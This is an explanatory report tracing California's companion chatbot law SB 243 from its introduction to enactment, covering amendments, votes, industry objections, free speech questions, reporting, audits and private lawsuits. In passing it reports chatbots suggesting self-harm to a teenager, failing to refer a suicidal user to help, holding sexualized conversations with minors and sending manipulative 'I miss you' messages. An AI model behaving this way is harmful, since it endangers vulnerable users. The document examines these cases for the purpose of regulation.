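# The legislative history of California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 (January to October 2025)

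## How the bill moved from introduction to the Assembly floor

SB 243 is a California law on companion chatbots, AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from the San Diego area, introduced it on 30 January 2025. Its text changed five times over the next seven months, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. The law applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. Among other duties, they must keep a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and take extra steps for users they know to be minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator directly. *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, from Padilla's office, describes the bill as the first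 of its kind in the country.

### The chatbots and the case behind the bill

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT can act as companions, but Replika and Character.AI sell companionship as the product. Legislative staff described how these services work in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), a bill analysis (the explanation that staff write for a committee or a floor vote). A user picks a ready-made character or designs one, sometimes with a backstory, and may pay $10 to $20 a month for more control over its looks, traits and voice. Replika charges for some relationship settings, such as "partner" or "spouse". Some chatbots send messages like "I miss you" when a user goes quiet. Staff wrote that Character.AI has more than 20 million users, who spend an average of about two hours a day on it, but they cited a statistics website rather than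 the company.

Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote in *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) that chatbots at their best could ease loneliness, support learning or improve a user's social skills. But they worried about dependence, and about what happens when a child or a person in crisis turns to a system with a limited understanding of emotion.

Throughout the year, Padilla returned to the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed a wrongful death suit in federal court in Orlando that October. She alleges that the company used addictive design and inappropriate subject matter to draw her son in. These allegations had not been proven in court when the Legislature heard them. Garcia appeared with Padilla at press conferences and, according to the Office of Senator Steve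 Padilla, testified for the bill at multiple hearings. StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025) reported that she said in July that the chatbot never referred her son to a suicide hotline and never told him it was an AI. The bill's crisis protocol and its required notice that a chatbot is not human correspond to these two complaints.

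*Bill to Limit Youth Chatbot Usage Gains Support In The Senate* (Symon, 2025) quotes Padilla describing a 10-year-old who asked an AI system for a fun challenge and got a dangerous one. Padilla also cited University of Cambridge research finding that children are more likely than adults to treat chatbots as quasi-human and to trust them.

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, backed the bill when Padilla introduced it. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, endorsed it on 3 February. Its head of tech policy advocacy, Amina Fazlullah, singled out the reporting duty, which she expected to show the public the scale of the harm. (The statement describes the bill as "introduced today", but the official date is 30 January.) Gus Stevenson, a technology adviser and early critic of the bill, told Symon that it would lead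 to age checks that children would click through. He preferred a permanent label in the chat window for every user.

### The steps a California bill takes

California's Legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly, and a bill needs three readings in each. The first reading is the formal introduction. The house then refers the bill to one or more policy committees, which judge its substance. Padilla's bill went to two policy committees in each house.

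A bill that may cost the state money goes next to the appropriations committee, which can place it on the suspense file, a list of bills with notable costs that members hold and decide on together. Many bills go no further. In 2024, for instance, the Assembly Appropriations Committee held AB 2652, a bill on AI in schools. A bill that the committee releases has its second reading and then its third, when the whole house debates and votes on it. If the second house has changed the text, the first house must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

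A bill's text can change without a committee voting on the change. The legislator carrying the bill can request author's amendments. The committee then sends the bill to the floor, where the house amends it and returns it to the same committee for its hearing. The second, third, fourth and fifth texts of SB 243 all resulted from this process. Staff comments can prompt such changes. For example, the Senate Judiciary analysis suggested that Padilla find a different recipient for operators' reports, and the next text named one.

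The table follows the official history in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which collects the bill's texts, votes and analyses. The count for 12 May comes from *CA SB243* (2025) on LegiScan, a bill-tracking service.

| Date (2025) | Stage | Ayes–noes | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Introduction (first text) | | |
| 14 February | Referral to Senate Judiciary and Senate Health | | |
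| 24 March | Author's amendments (second text) | | |
| 28 March | Author's amendments (third text) | | |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary | 12–0 | 1 |
| 21 April | Author's amendments (fourth text) | | |
| 30 April | Senate Health | 8–0 | 3 |
| 12 May | Senate Appropriations, to the suspense file | 7–0 | 0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations, off the suspense file | 5–0 | 2 |
| 3 June | Senate floor | 28–5 | 7 |
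| 9 June | Referral to Assembly Privacy and Assembly Judiciary | | |
| 3 July | Author's amendments (fifth text) | | |
| 8 July | Assembly Privacy | 11–1 | 3 |
| 15 July | Assembly Judiciary | 9–1 | 2 |
| 20 August | Assembly Appropriations, to the suspense file | | |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations, off the suspense file | 13–1 | 1 |
| 2 September | Second reading in the Assembly | | |
| 4 September | Amendments on the Assembly floor (sixth text) | | |

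### Through the Senate

Padilla cancelled a first hearing set for 1 April, amended the bill again and took it to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 8 April. Before the hearing, he and Garcia held a press conference. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots* quotes Mikey Hothi of Common Sense Media, who compared the moment to the rise of social media and warned of "blood on our hands" if lawmakers did nothing. Character.AI responded more mildly than the trade groups. A spokesperson said the company already gave minors a separate model and welcomed working with lawmakers.

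The trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill, along with the California Chamber of Commerce. They called it overbroad and objected that it would cover general-purpose AI models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, objected on free speech grounds. Asked about that objection, Padilla said, "I don't see the First Amendment issue, personally." The committee's staff did see an issue, and explained in their analysis that a law restricting speech because of its content survives in court only if it serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. The committee passed the bill 12–0.

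The Senate Health Committee passed the bill 8–0 on 30 April. Its staff cited California's 2023 suicide rate among people aged 15 to 24, which was 8.9 per 100,000, compared with 13.5 nationally. They also noted that two state youth suicide prevention projects were due to end that summer.

The Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on 12 May and released it 5–0 on 23 May. On 3 June the full Senate passed it by an official count of 28–5, seven more votes than it needed. CalMatters names all five opponents. LegiScan's history of the bill also gives 28–5, but its list of roll calls gives 28–4 with eight absences instead of seven, apparently because it counts one opponent as absent.

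### Through the Assembly committees

Padilla again cancelled a first hearing, this one set for 24 June, and amended the bill before the Assembly's privacy committee met on 8 July. The meeting opened without the quorum needed to vote. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), acting chair Josh Lowenthal, a coauthor of the bill, explains that members will start as a subcommittee, which can hear witnesses but not vote. Three members had sent substitutes.

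The industry coalition wanted general-purpose models excluded from the bill, arguing that people are less likely to mistake them for humans. Committee staff replied that deception was not the main concern. They wrote that people also form intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots, and cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. The committee then voted 11–1.

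A week later, at the Assembly Judiciary Committee, Padilla sounded more accommodating on free speech than in April. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) quotes him offering to "continue to work on addressing the First Amendment concerns". TechNet's Robert Boykin told members that the industry agreed with the bill's intent but found its definitions far too broad. By then eight organizations had registered support and five opposition, up from four each in April.

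The official count at Assembly Judiciary on 15 July was 9–1, but the Daily Journal reported 7–0. The newspaper may have reported the tally before the last members voted, though this is a guess. California committees often leave a roll call open. Senator Roger Niello did so on other bills at the 8 April hearing "for others to catch up", according to the transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025).

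The Assembly Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 20 August and passed it 13–1 on 29 August. The bill had its second reading on 2 September. Its last and most disputed amendments came two days later, and the final votes followed on 10 and 11 September.

### What the bill would cost the state

The two appropriations committees broadly agreed about one of the bill's two costs but disagreed about the other, the work of the Office of Suicide Prevention. The office, part of the California Department of Public Health, would collect operators' annual reports and publish the data. Senate staff called the department's costs unknown and potentially significant, while Assembly staff called them minor and absorbable. The office's task was the same in both versions of the bill, so the amendments do not explain the difference. The Assembly estimate looks more reliable because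 it cites the department itself, which reported that its existing staff could do the work.

Both committees expected costs for the courts because the bill created a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public prosecutor. Senate staff estimated that an eight-hour court day cost about $10,500 in staff time. They warned that more than ten such days could bring the total to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that lawsuits over the law's constitutionality might cost even more. Assembly staff used a figure of about $1,000 per courtroom hour. Neither committee forecast how many people would sue, so neither could estimate a total. At the July hearing, according to the Daily Journal, Padilla described the state court system as "on the verge of collapse" but argued that the harm the bill addressed needed its own remedy.

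### Who voted no

Eight legislators voted against the bill before September. No senator did so in committee, but five did in the June floor vote: Alvarado-Gil, Choi, Grove, Jones and Strickland. In the Assembly, each committee had one no vote, from DeMaio in Privacy, Sanchez in Judiciary and Tangipa in Appropriations.

The roll calls and staff analyses do not record the reasons for these votes. The organized opponents gave many reasons, but the eight may not have shared them.

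Missing votes are even harder to interpret. The bill needed 21 ayes on the Senate floor regardless of attendance, so not voting had the same effect as voting no, but it did not necessarily signal opposition. Senator Susan Rubio, whom LegiScan lists among the bill's sponsors, has no recorded vote in the Health Committee and voted aye in June. Senator Grayson voted aye in Appropriations but has no recorded vote on the floor. Senator Grove has no recorded vote in Health and voted no in June. *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows Hoover, Lackey and Petrie-Norris as not voting in that committee, and the first two were substitutes for absent colleagues.

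Assemblymember Sanchez cast the only vote against the bill in the Judiciary Committee on 15 July, then voted for it in the Appropriations Committee on 29 August. Both votes were on the 3 July version of the text.

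## Changes to which chatbots were covered and how they had to treat users

Padilla's March amendments broadened the bill, and the 4 September amendments reversed much of that. The table compares four of the six texts, all of which CalMatters reproduces. It omits the 21 April text, which changed none of these provisions, and the 3 July text, which changed only the warning about minors, requiring it to appear wherever users access the service, such as in the app or the browser.

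| | 30 January | 24 March | 28 March | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | User-created characters | Virtual characters, except customer-service bots | Companion chatbots, except customer-service bots | Companion chatbots, with more exemptions |
| Rewards and engagement | Limits for minors | Limits for all users | Limits for all users | No limits |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Periodically | Periodically | At the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors |
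| Crisis protocol | None | For what users express | For what users express; publication required | For preventing harmful output, with referrals; publication required |
| Warning that chatbots may not suit some minors | To minors and their parents | To users | To users | To users |
| Sexual content | No rule | No rule | No rule | Limits for known minors |

### Which chatbots the bill covered

The January text defined a chatbot as a "user-created character" that runs on AI, can hold open-ended conversations and seems to have its own personality and perspectives. Read literally, this left out characters designed by companies, including the ready-made ones on many companion apps. On 24 March Padilla replaced "user-created" with "virtual" and excluded bots used only for customer service. The bill still covered only characters, so it might not have applied to a general assistant with no particular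 persona.

Four days later Padilla dropped the word "character" and introduced the term "companion chatbot". Under the new definition, a system must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", regardless of how the company markets it.

TechNet, which wanted general-purpose models left out, asked whether a model that conducts a mock interview would meet a social need, and whether one that draws on earlier queries would sustain a relationship. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered in *Companion chatbots* (2025), their analysis for the July hearing. They cited the psychologist Abraham Maslow's account of social needs, in which people need to belong and usually meet that need through friends, partners and family. Staff wrote that a mock interview would not normally amount to such a relationship, but that remembering past conversations is a basic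 part of how relationships develop.

That reply deals with the mock interview, but the bill still covers general-purpose models. The definition depends only on what a model can do, and the same model can conduct an interview and play a romantic partner. In a letter to fellow legislators on 27 August, Padilla (2025) called it "necessary" for the bill to keep applying to models like ChatGPT. The letter cited the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents had just sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer.

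The September amendments kept the definition and added exemptions, each with conditions:

- The customer-service exemption grew to include bots used only for a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance.
- A video-game bot is exempt if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
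- A stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, is exempt if it does not sustain a relationship or produce output likely to stir emotion in the user.

Because the first exemption includes the word "only", it does not appear to cover ChatGPT, which people use for office work but also for other purposes. The Assembly's September floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), repeats word for word from the July analysis TechNet's complaint that the bill still covered general-purpose models. The complaint was therefore not a response to the new exemptions, but it still applied because the core definition had not changed.

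The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data privacy, also found the final scope uncertain, especially for general-purpose tools. Its *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that deals repeatedly with the same customer, which might or might not count as sustaining a relationship. It also calls California's definition slightly broader than New York's, which refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and send unsolicited prompts.

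### The reward and engagement clause

Until September, the bill required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after "an inconsistent number of actions", and from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

Psychologists call the first practice variable reinforcement, which is how slot machines work. Any pull might pay out, so a losing player has a reason to try again. The bill never defined what counts as a reward in a conversation. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of an unprompted "I miss you". That message fits the second practice better, since its obvious purpose is to bring the user back.

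The clause at first protected only minors. Padilla struck the word "minor" on 24 March, which extended it to adults.

The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, defended the clause in a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the analysis for the April hearing. The group called chatbots "persuasive agents" and argued that variable rewards could lead to compulsive use. It said such rewards had long increased the use of other digital products, often harming mental health and undermining informed consent. The quoted passage cites no research on variable rewards in chatbots, so the argument depends on the comparison with other products.

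The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the clause would violate the First Amendment. It called the clause a blanket restriction on speech and doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what "all users, especially adults," could experience.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the clause restricted speech because of its content. One sign of such a restriction is that officials must examine a message to decide whether someone has broken the law. If the clause was content-based, courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve a significant interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option.

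A court would have to read what the chatbot wrote to decide whether it had encouraged more use. The Foundation therefore had a plausible case for strict scrutiny, at least on that half of the clause. A limit on the timing of rewards might have been easier to defend as content-neutral, although someone would still have had to decide which messages were rewards.

The clause was also broad, covering encouragement of any "increased" use, although the pediatricians and the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff described it as a limit on "excessive" engagement. This breadth made it hard to present the clause as the least restrictive option, and extending it to adults made that harder. Limiting it to minors might not have saved it, however. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted that California's 2024 law against addictive feeds for minors was already under a court injunction.

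Neither judiciary committee's staff predicted whether the reward and engagement clause would survive a constitutional challenge. Senate staff described it as an attempt to respond to the addictive nature of these interactions, and set out the legal tests without applying them. In the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025), staff wrote that the state had a compelling interest in protecting people from emotionally manipulative AI, which would meet one part of strict scrutiny. Their constitutional analysis then covered the bill's reports and notices but did not address the clause.

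The September amendments deleted the clause without replacing it, and the official analyses give no reason. Padilla had offered in July to keep working on First Amendment concerns, and TechNet objected that month to several other provisions in a letter, but not to this one. First Amendment concerns are therefore the most likely reason for the deletion, though companies may have lobbied against the clause without leaving a public record.

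The deletion was also easy to miss. The Assembly's floor analysis omits it from a list of recent changes. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), prepared for the Senate's final vote on 11 September, says the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill's requirements but does not mention the clause. It still reprints the Foundation's objection to the clause, citing it as Section 22602(a), although by then that section was the notice that a chatbot is not human. A senator relying on the analysis could have detected the deletion only by noticing that the objection no longer matched anything in its list of provisions.

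### Notices to users and parents

The first two texts required operators to remind users "periodically" that a chatbot was not human, without setting an interval. The 28 March text required a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that.

TechNet called these reminders unnecessary for general-purpose models and said a 2018 California law already required bots to identify themselves. But that law applies only when someone uses a bot to deceive people to sell them something or influence their vote.

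Assembly Judiciary staff expected the three-hour notices to survive a constitutional challenge. They relied on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets states require factual, uncontroversial disclosures reasonably related to a substantial government interest. Staff added only that courts might examine how often the notice had to appear. Free speech concerns therefore do little to explain why the September amendments removed the notices for most users. The change largely met TechNet's objection.

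The text that Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a general notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. It does not specify when the notice must appear, although the Assembly's floor analysis puts it at the beginning of the interaction. New York's law requires notices at the start and every three hours, the schedule that California dropped for most users.

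The reasonable person standard refers to a hypothetical ordinary user, so an operator that clearly labels its characters as AI could argue that it owes adults no further notice, whatever a particular user believes. Assembly staff had described a Belgian man who came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person and later died by suicide. Under the final law, a belief like his would not be enough to require a notice, because a court would ask whether a reasonable person would also have been misled.

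The January text required operators to give minors and their parents or guardians a separate warning that chatbots may not suit some minors. The 24 March text required the warning only for "a user", and later versions did not restore the notice to parents. A general warning is easier to provide because operators do not need to identify minors or find their parents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation still considered it overbroad because it was based on the assumption that every chatbot covered by the bill posed a risk to minors.

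TechNet complained in a July letter that "disclosures to minor users" would force companies to verify ages. Staff replied that the bill required no such disclosures, which was correct at the time. The September amendments added some, but only for users the operator knows are minors.

### The crisis protocol

The January text did not require a crisis protocol. On 24 March, Padilla amended the bill to bar an operator from letting its chatbot engage with users unless the operator had a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. The protocol had to include a referral to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. The 28 March version also required operators to publish details of the protocol on their websites.

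These versions dealt with what users expressed about suicide or self-harm. They did not require operators to stop a chatbot from raising these subjects itself, although operators would have had to report how often this happened. Some of the cases before the committees involved chatbots that did this. According to a *Washington Post* report quoted by Senate staff, a chatbot on Character.AI suggested self-harm to a 17-year-old as a way of coping with sadness.

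The September text requires a protocol for "preventing the production" of suicide and self-harm content and keeps the referral for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. This is one of the few places where the September amendments increased operators' obligations. The drafting is awkward because it presents the referral, which is a response to the user, as a way of preventing harmful output.

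The law specifies little else about the protocol. Assembly privacy staff wrote in July that the protocol had to interrupt the conversation immediately, but none of the bill's six texts required this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide. It objected that operators could not tell what protocol would be adequate, particularly because the bill introduced the required elements with the words "including, but not limited to". Those words remain in the final law.

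The Future of Privacy Forum also pointed out that operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to recognize users in crisis, which could conflict with their duties under privacy law.

### Known minors and sexual content

The September amendments created three duties towards users whom operators know to be minors. Operators must disclose that the user is interacting with AI. They must also remind the user, at least every three hours in a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. These reminders must be on "by default", which suggests that someone can turn them off, though the law does not specify who.

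The third duty requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. Written sexual role-play appears to fall outside this rule unless the chatbot makes such a statement. Megan Garcia's lawsuit alleges that her son had highly sexualized conversations with a chatbot, so the rule might not have covered much of what she describes.

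All three duties depend on what the operator "knows", which the law does not define. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote that the word's meaning may depend on the information an operator collects and on AB 1043, another 2025 California law. Under AB 1043, app developers request a signal of a user's age range from an app store or operating system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) explains that a developer that receives this signal legally has actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. These signals could extend the three duties to many more minors.

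SB 300, Padilla's January 2026 attempt to strengthen the law, would have applied the duties when an operator had "actual knowledge" that a user was a minor. The staff analysis of the bill presented this as a change in the threshold, but it is unclear how "actual knowledge" differs from SB 243's "knows". The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, had already read SB 243's September wording as requiring actual knowledge.

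SB 300's other, clearer change would have required operators to prevent the sexual content, rather than take reasonable measures to prevent it. TechNet and its allies defended the reasonable measures standard and argued that nobody had yet had a chance to see how the original law worked.

### A seven-hour conversation

The table shows which notices the operator would have to give a user during an unbroken seven-hour conversation with a companion chatbot.

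| User | 3 July text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Not-human notice at the start, three hours and six hours | Not-human notice only if a reasonable person would be misled |
| Known minor | Not-human notice at the start, three hours and six hours | Disclosure of AI, then a break reminder and not-human notice at three and six hours |
| Minor whose age the operator does not know | Not-human notice at the start, three hours and six hours | Not-human notice only if a reasonable person would be misled |

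The July text treated all users alike, including in its clause on rewards and engagement. Under the final law, only users the operator knows are minors get the break reminders and the limits on sexual content, so a 15-year-old who enters a false birth date may be treated as an adult. Both versions require a referral to a crisis service if any user expresses suicidal thoughts.

Many conversations would end before the first three-hour reminder. Assembly staff put average use of Character.AI at about two hours a day, and a user known to be a minor who stopped after two hours would receive only the disclosure that the chatbot is AI. Neither text specifies whether the three hours start over after a pause.

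## Changes to reporting, audits and the right to sue

The first text of SB 243 required annual reports and outside audits to check operators' compliance, and gave injured users no right to sue. The final law requires a different kind of report, drops the audits and adds a right to sue. The table omits the 28 March text, which only replaced "chatbot" with "companion chatbot" in these provisions. "Suicidal ideation" is the clinical term for thoughts of suicide.

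| | 30 January | 24 March | 21 April | 3 July | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Suicidal ideation detected in minors; later attempts and deaths among them; times a chatbot raised the subject | Suicidal ideation detected in any user; times a chatbot raised the subject | As on 24 March | As on 24 March | Crisis referrals issued; descriptions of protocols |
| Recipient | Department of Health Care Services | Department of Health Care Services | Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | As on 21 April | As on 21 April |
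| Start of reporting | No date given | No date given | No date given | No date given | 1 July 2027 |
| Audits | Regular, by a third party | Regular, by a third party | Regular, by a third party | Regular, by an independent third party, with a public summary | None |
| Right to sue | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What operators had to report

Operators would have struggled to count the suicide attempts and deaths that the January text asked for. They can scan messages, but they would usually learn of a user's death only from the family, the press or a lawsuit. They would also have needed to know who the user was to match the death to an earlier conversation. California was still working on a similar problem. According to the Senate Health Committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, a pilot program in ten counties was testing ways to report youth suicides and attempts quickly enough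 for schools and communities to respond.

Padilla removed both counts on 24 March, and no committee analysis explains why. This left the report with no measure of what happened to users after a chatbot conversation. On the same day he extended the count of suicidal ideation from minors to all users. The California State Association of Psychiatrists nevertheless praised the bill for tracking suicidal ideation "among minor users", and the Senate's analysis still quoted that praise on 11 September, a week after the count was removed from the bill.

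The 21 April text directed the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention instead of the Department of Health Care Services, and required the office to publish the data. Senate Judiciary Committee staff had earlier suggested a change of recipient and noted that the bill did not specify what the department should do with the reports. The office was a sensible choice because state law already made it responsible for monitoring and sharing data on suicide. The timing suggests that Padilla followed the staff's advice, although no document confirms it.

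The September amendments replaced both remaining counts. Operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal ideation, and for preventing chatbot responses about it. Reporting begins on 1 July 2027, so the first reports should cover referrals made in 2026. The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support over the amendments. Its letter, quoted in the Legislature's floor analysis, called the 2027 start "an unacceptably long wait for transparency".

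The same amendments required operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", in the words of the signed law reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). This requirement seems out of place, since operators no longer have to report how much suicidal ideation they find. It could still matter, because an operator has to recognize suicidal thoughts before it can refer the user to a hotline. But the law does not define "evidence-based" or require operators to explain their methods beyond describing their protocols.

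### Free speech and the reports

The counts in the July text carried a constitutional risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of a state law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories of speech such as hate speech and misinformation. The court found that the law compelled speech based on its content and that the state could have pursued its aims in less burdensome ways.

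Assembly Judiciary Committee staff saw a resemblance to SB 243, which would have required operators to identify and count conversations about suicide. They also saw differences, because SB 243 did not ask companies to define controversial categories or adopt a particular policy on speech, and the state clearly had a compelling interest in identifying suicide risk. Staff added that Padilla was interested in narrowing the reporting section. According to the Daily Journal, at the July hearing he also raised the legal risk that federal law might override the bill.

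*X Corp.* is therefore the best-documented explanation for the September changes to the report, although none of the later analyses confirms it. If *X Corp.* was the reason, the new wording solves only part of the problem. A count of referrals is probably easier to defend, since it records what the operator did rather than what users and chatbots said. But the descriptions of protocols resemble the reports at issue in *X Corp.* more closely than the old counts did, because they disclose how a company handles a category of speech. The state could answer that the extra burden is small, since operators must already publish details of their crisis protocols.

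### The same year under two versions

Suppose an operator detects suicidal ideation 100 times in a year and issues 80 crisis referrals. Its chatbot also brings up suicide five times. For simplicity, assume each detection should have led to its own referral.

| | July text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 detections | Reported | Not reported |
| 80 referrals | Not reported | Reported |
| 5 times the chatbot raised suicide | Reported | Not reported |
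| Descriptions of protocols | Not reported | Reported |

Neither report would show the 20 cases in which a user should have received a referral but did not. Under the July text, the public would see 100 detections but not the number of referrals. Under the final law, the public would see 80 referrals, the same number reported by an operator that detected 80 cases and made a referral in every one. The operator could not add the missing figure to its report, because both texts limit the report to the listed items.

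The final law also drops the requirement to report how many times a chatbot brought up suicide, the only figure in the report required by the July version of the bill that measured the chatbot's own behavior. Operators must have a protocol to prevent such output and must describe it, but they do not have to report how often the protocol fails.

The July figures would also have been hard to interpret. An operator with better detection would report more suicidal ideation and might look worse than a competitor that missed most of it. The number of referrals has the same weakness. Neither version requires operators to report how many people use their service, so readers could not calculate a rate from the reports alone.

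### Audits

The audits were meant to check compliance with every duty in the bill, but the text did not specify how often "regular" audits had to take place, what standards auditors should apply or what qualifications they needed. It also did not give auditors a right to see particular records or set a penalty for operators that failed an audit. A separate bill, AB 1405, proposed minimum standards for AI auditors and a way for them to enroll with a state agency. The Assembly Appropriations Committee listed AB 1405 as related legislation, but SB 243 did not require operators to use auditors who met those standards.

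In April, Senate Judiciary staff suggested requiring an "independent" third party so that the assessment would be more objective. The 3 July text added that word, but no document shows that the suggestion caused the change. The July text also required operators to post a free "high-level summary" of the results, which the staff had not proposed.

TechNet and its allies argued that reports and audits would add "significant costs" for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. They gave no figures in the letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. Committee staff replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal ideation and direct users to help, so the companies probably already tracked how often this happened. The staff accepted that audits might cost money, but argued that they would stop companies from "grading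 their own homework".

The reply is more convincing for reporting than for audits. A company that already keeps the numbers should spend little to send them to the state once a year, but hiring an outside auditor is a new expense. The reply also applies only to large developers, while SB 243 has no exemption for small operators, which may lack detection systems or the money to pay an auditor.

The September amendments deleted the audits and the public summary, and the official analyses give no reason. Free speech concerns do not explain the deletion well, since Assembly Judiciary staff had raised none about audits. The change did remove the audit costs that TechNet had complained about. That complaint appears in the Legislature's floor analysis of the July text but not in its final analysis of the September text, even though the bill still required operators to file reports.

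The amendments removed the audits and took the two counts out of the reports. The final analysis says the amendments replaced the audits "with self-reporting", which is misleading because the bill had required operators to report on themselves since January, and the July text required both reports and audits. The Senate's analysis says more accurately that the amendments "eliminate third-party auditing requirements".

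The Assembly's wording has some merit, since the new reports must describe protocols that an auditor might otherwise have examined. But the descriptions show the public only what an operator intends to do. An auditor could have tested whether the protocols worked, for example by checking the 20 missing referrals in the invented case above.

Padilla proposed audits again the next year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a bill to protect children from chatbots that would require independent audits every year. SB 243 had not specified how often audits should take place.

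### The right to sue

The private right of action entered the bill on 24 March, and its terms did not change afterwards. A person who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" can seek an injunction, which could require the operator to comply. That person can also recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. The March text also preserved rights under other laws, so a family can still bring a wrongful death claim like Megan Garcia's.

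"Injury in fact" is a legal test for who may sue. Assembly Judiciary staff explained that the harm must be concrete, affect the person suing, and be actual or imminent. A user could not sue just because a notice failed to appear, but one who received no crisis referral and then suffered a mental health episode might have a claim. Staff expected the $1,000 minimum to matter little, since actual damages would almost certainly be higher.

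That prediction may be too confident, because the law does not define what counts as a single violation. If a minor suffered harm after an operator missed 40 of the required three-hour reminders, and a court treated each missed reminder as a separate violation, the minimum damages would be $40,000. Actual damages for some emotional injuries could be less than that.

### Private suits or the Attorney General

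TechNet wanted the Attorney General to be the only enforcer. It argued that private suits would punish operators for trivial mistakes, such as a glitch that stopped a three-hour notice from appearing. It also said that private suits were open to abuse and encouraged confidential settlements, from which other companies could learn nothing. It believed a single public enforcer would apply the law more consistently and could advise companies on how to comply. AB 410, another chatbot bill that California lawmakers were considering that year, relied on public prosecutors for enforcement.

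Because the law requires an injury, a missed notice that harms no one should not lead to a successful claim, which resolves much of the complaint about glitches. TechNet's argument about consistency is more persuasive, because the law does not define an adequate crisis protocol or when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, and it does not authorize any agency to issue guidance on these questions. Companies will have to learn the answers from court decisions, and there will be fewer decisions if most cases settle.

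The main argument for private suits is that a public office has to choose its cases and may pass over a serious injury to one user. Private suits also compensate the person harmed, who can find a lawyer more easily if legal fees are recoverable. The law could have allowed both public and private enforcement, and TechNet's case for public enforcement gives no reason to bar private suits when the state declines to act.

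SB 243 gives the Attorney General no specific role. Only people who can show that a violation injured them can sue under it. State prosecutors might still act under California's general law against unlawful business practices, because SB 243 leaves other remedies in place.

The right to sue works poorly for enforcing the reporting duty, because it will usually be hard to find a user harmed by an operator's false or missing report. The Office of Suicide Prevention must publish the data it receives, but SB 243 gives it no power to demand a missing report, check the figures or fine the operator.

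Users may also find it harder to discover violations without the public audit summaries. Someone who sues can seek internal records through the court, but first needs enough information to bring a case.

Industry groups were still objecting to the private right of action in 2026, when they opposed SB 300's stricter rule on sexual content. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), TechNet and its allies warned of "a de facto strict liability regime", in which a company could be liable for a single failure however careful it had been. Committee staff replied that a liability risk that large would raise serious questions about whether the products were safe for minors. Padilla's SB 1119 would let both public prosecutors and harmed children sue.

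## The September amendments, the final votes and the governor's signature

### Padilla's letter about Adam Raine

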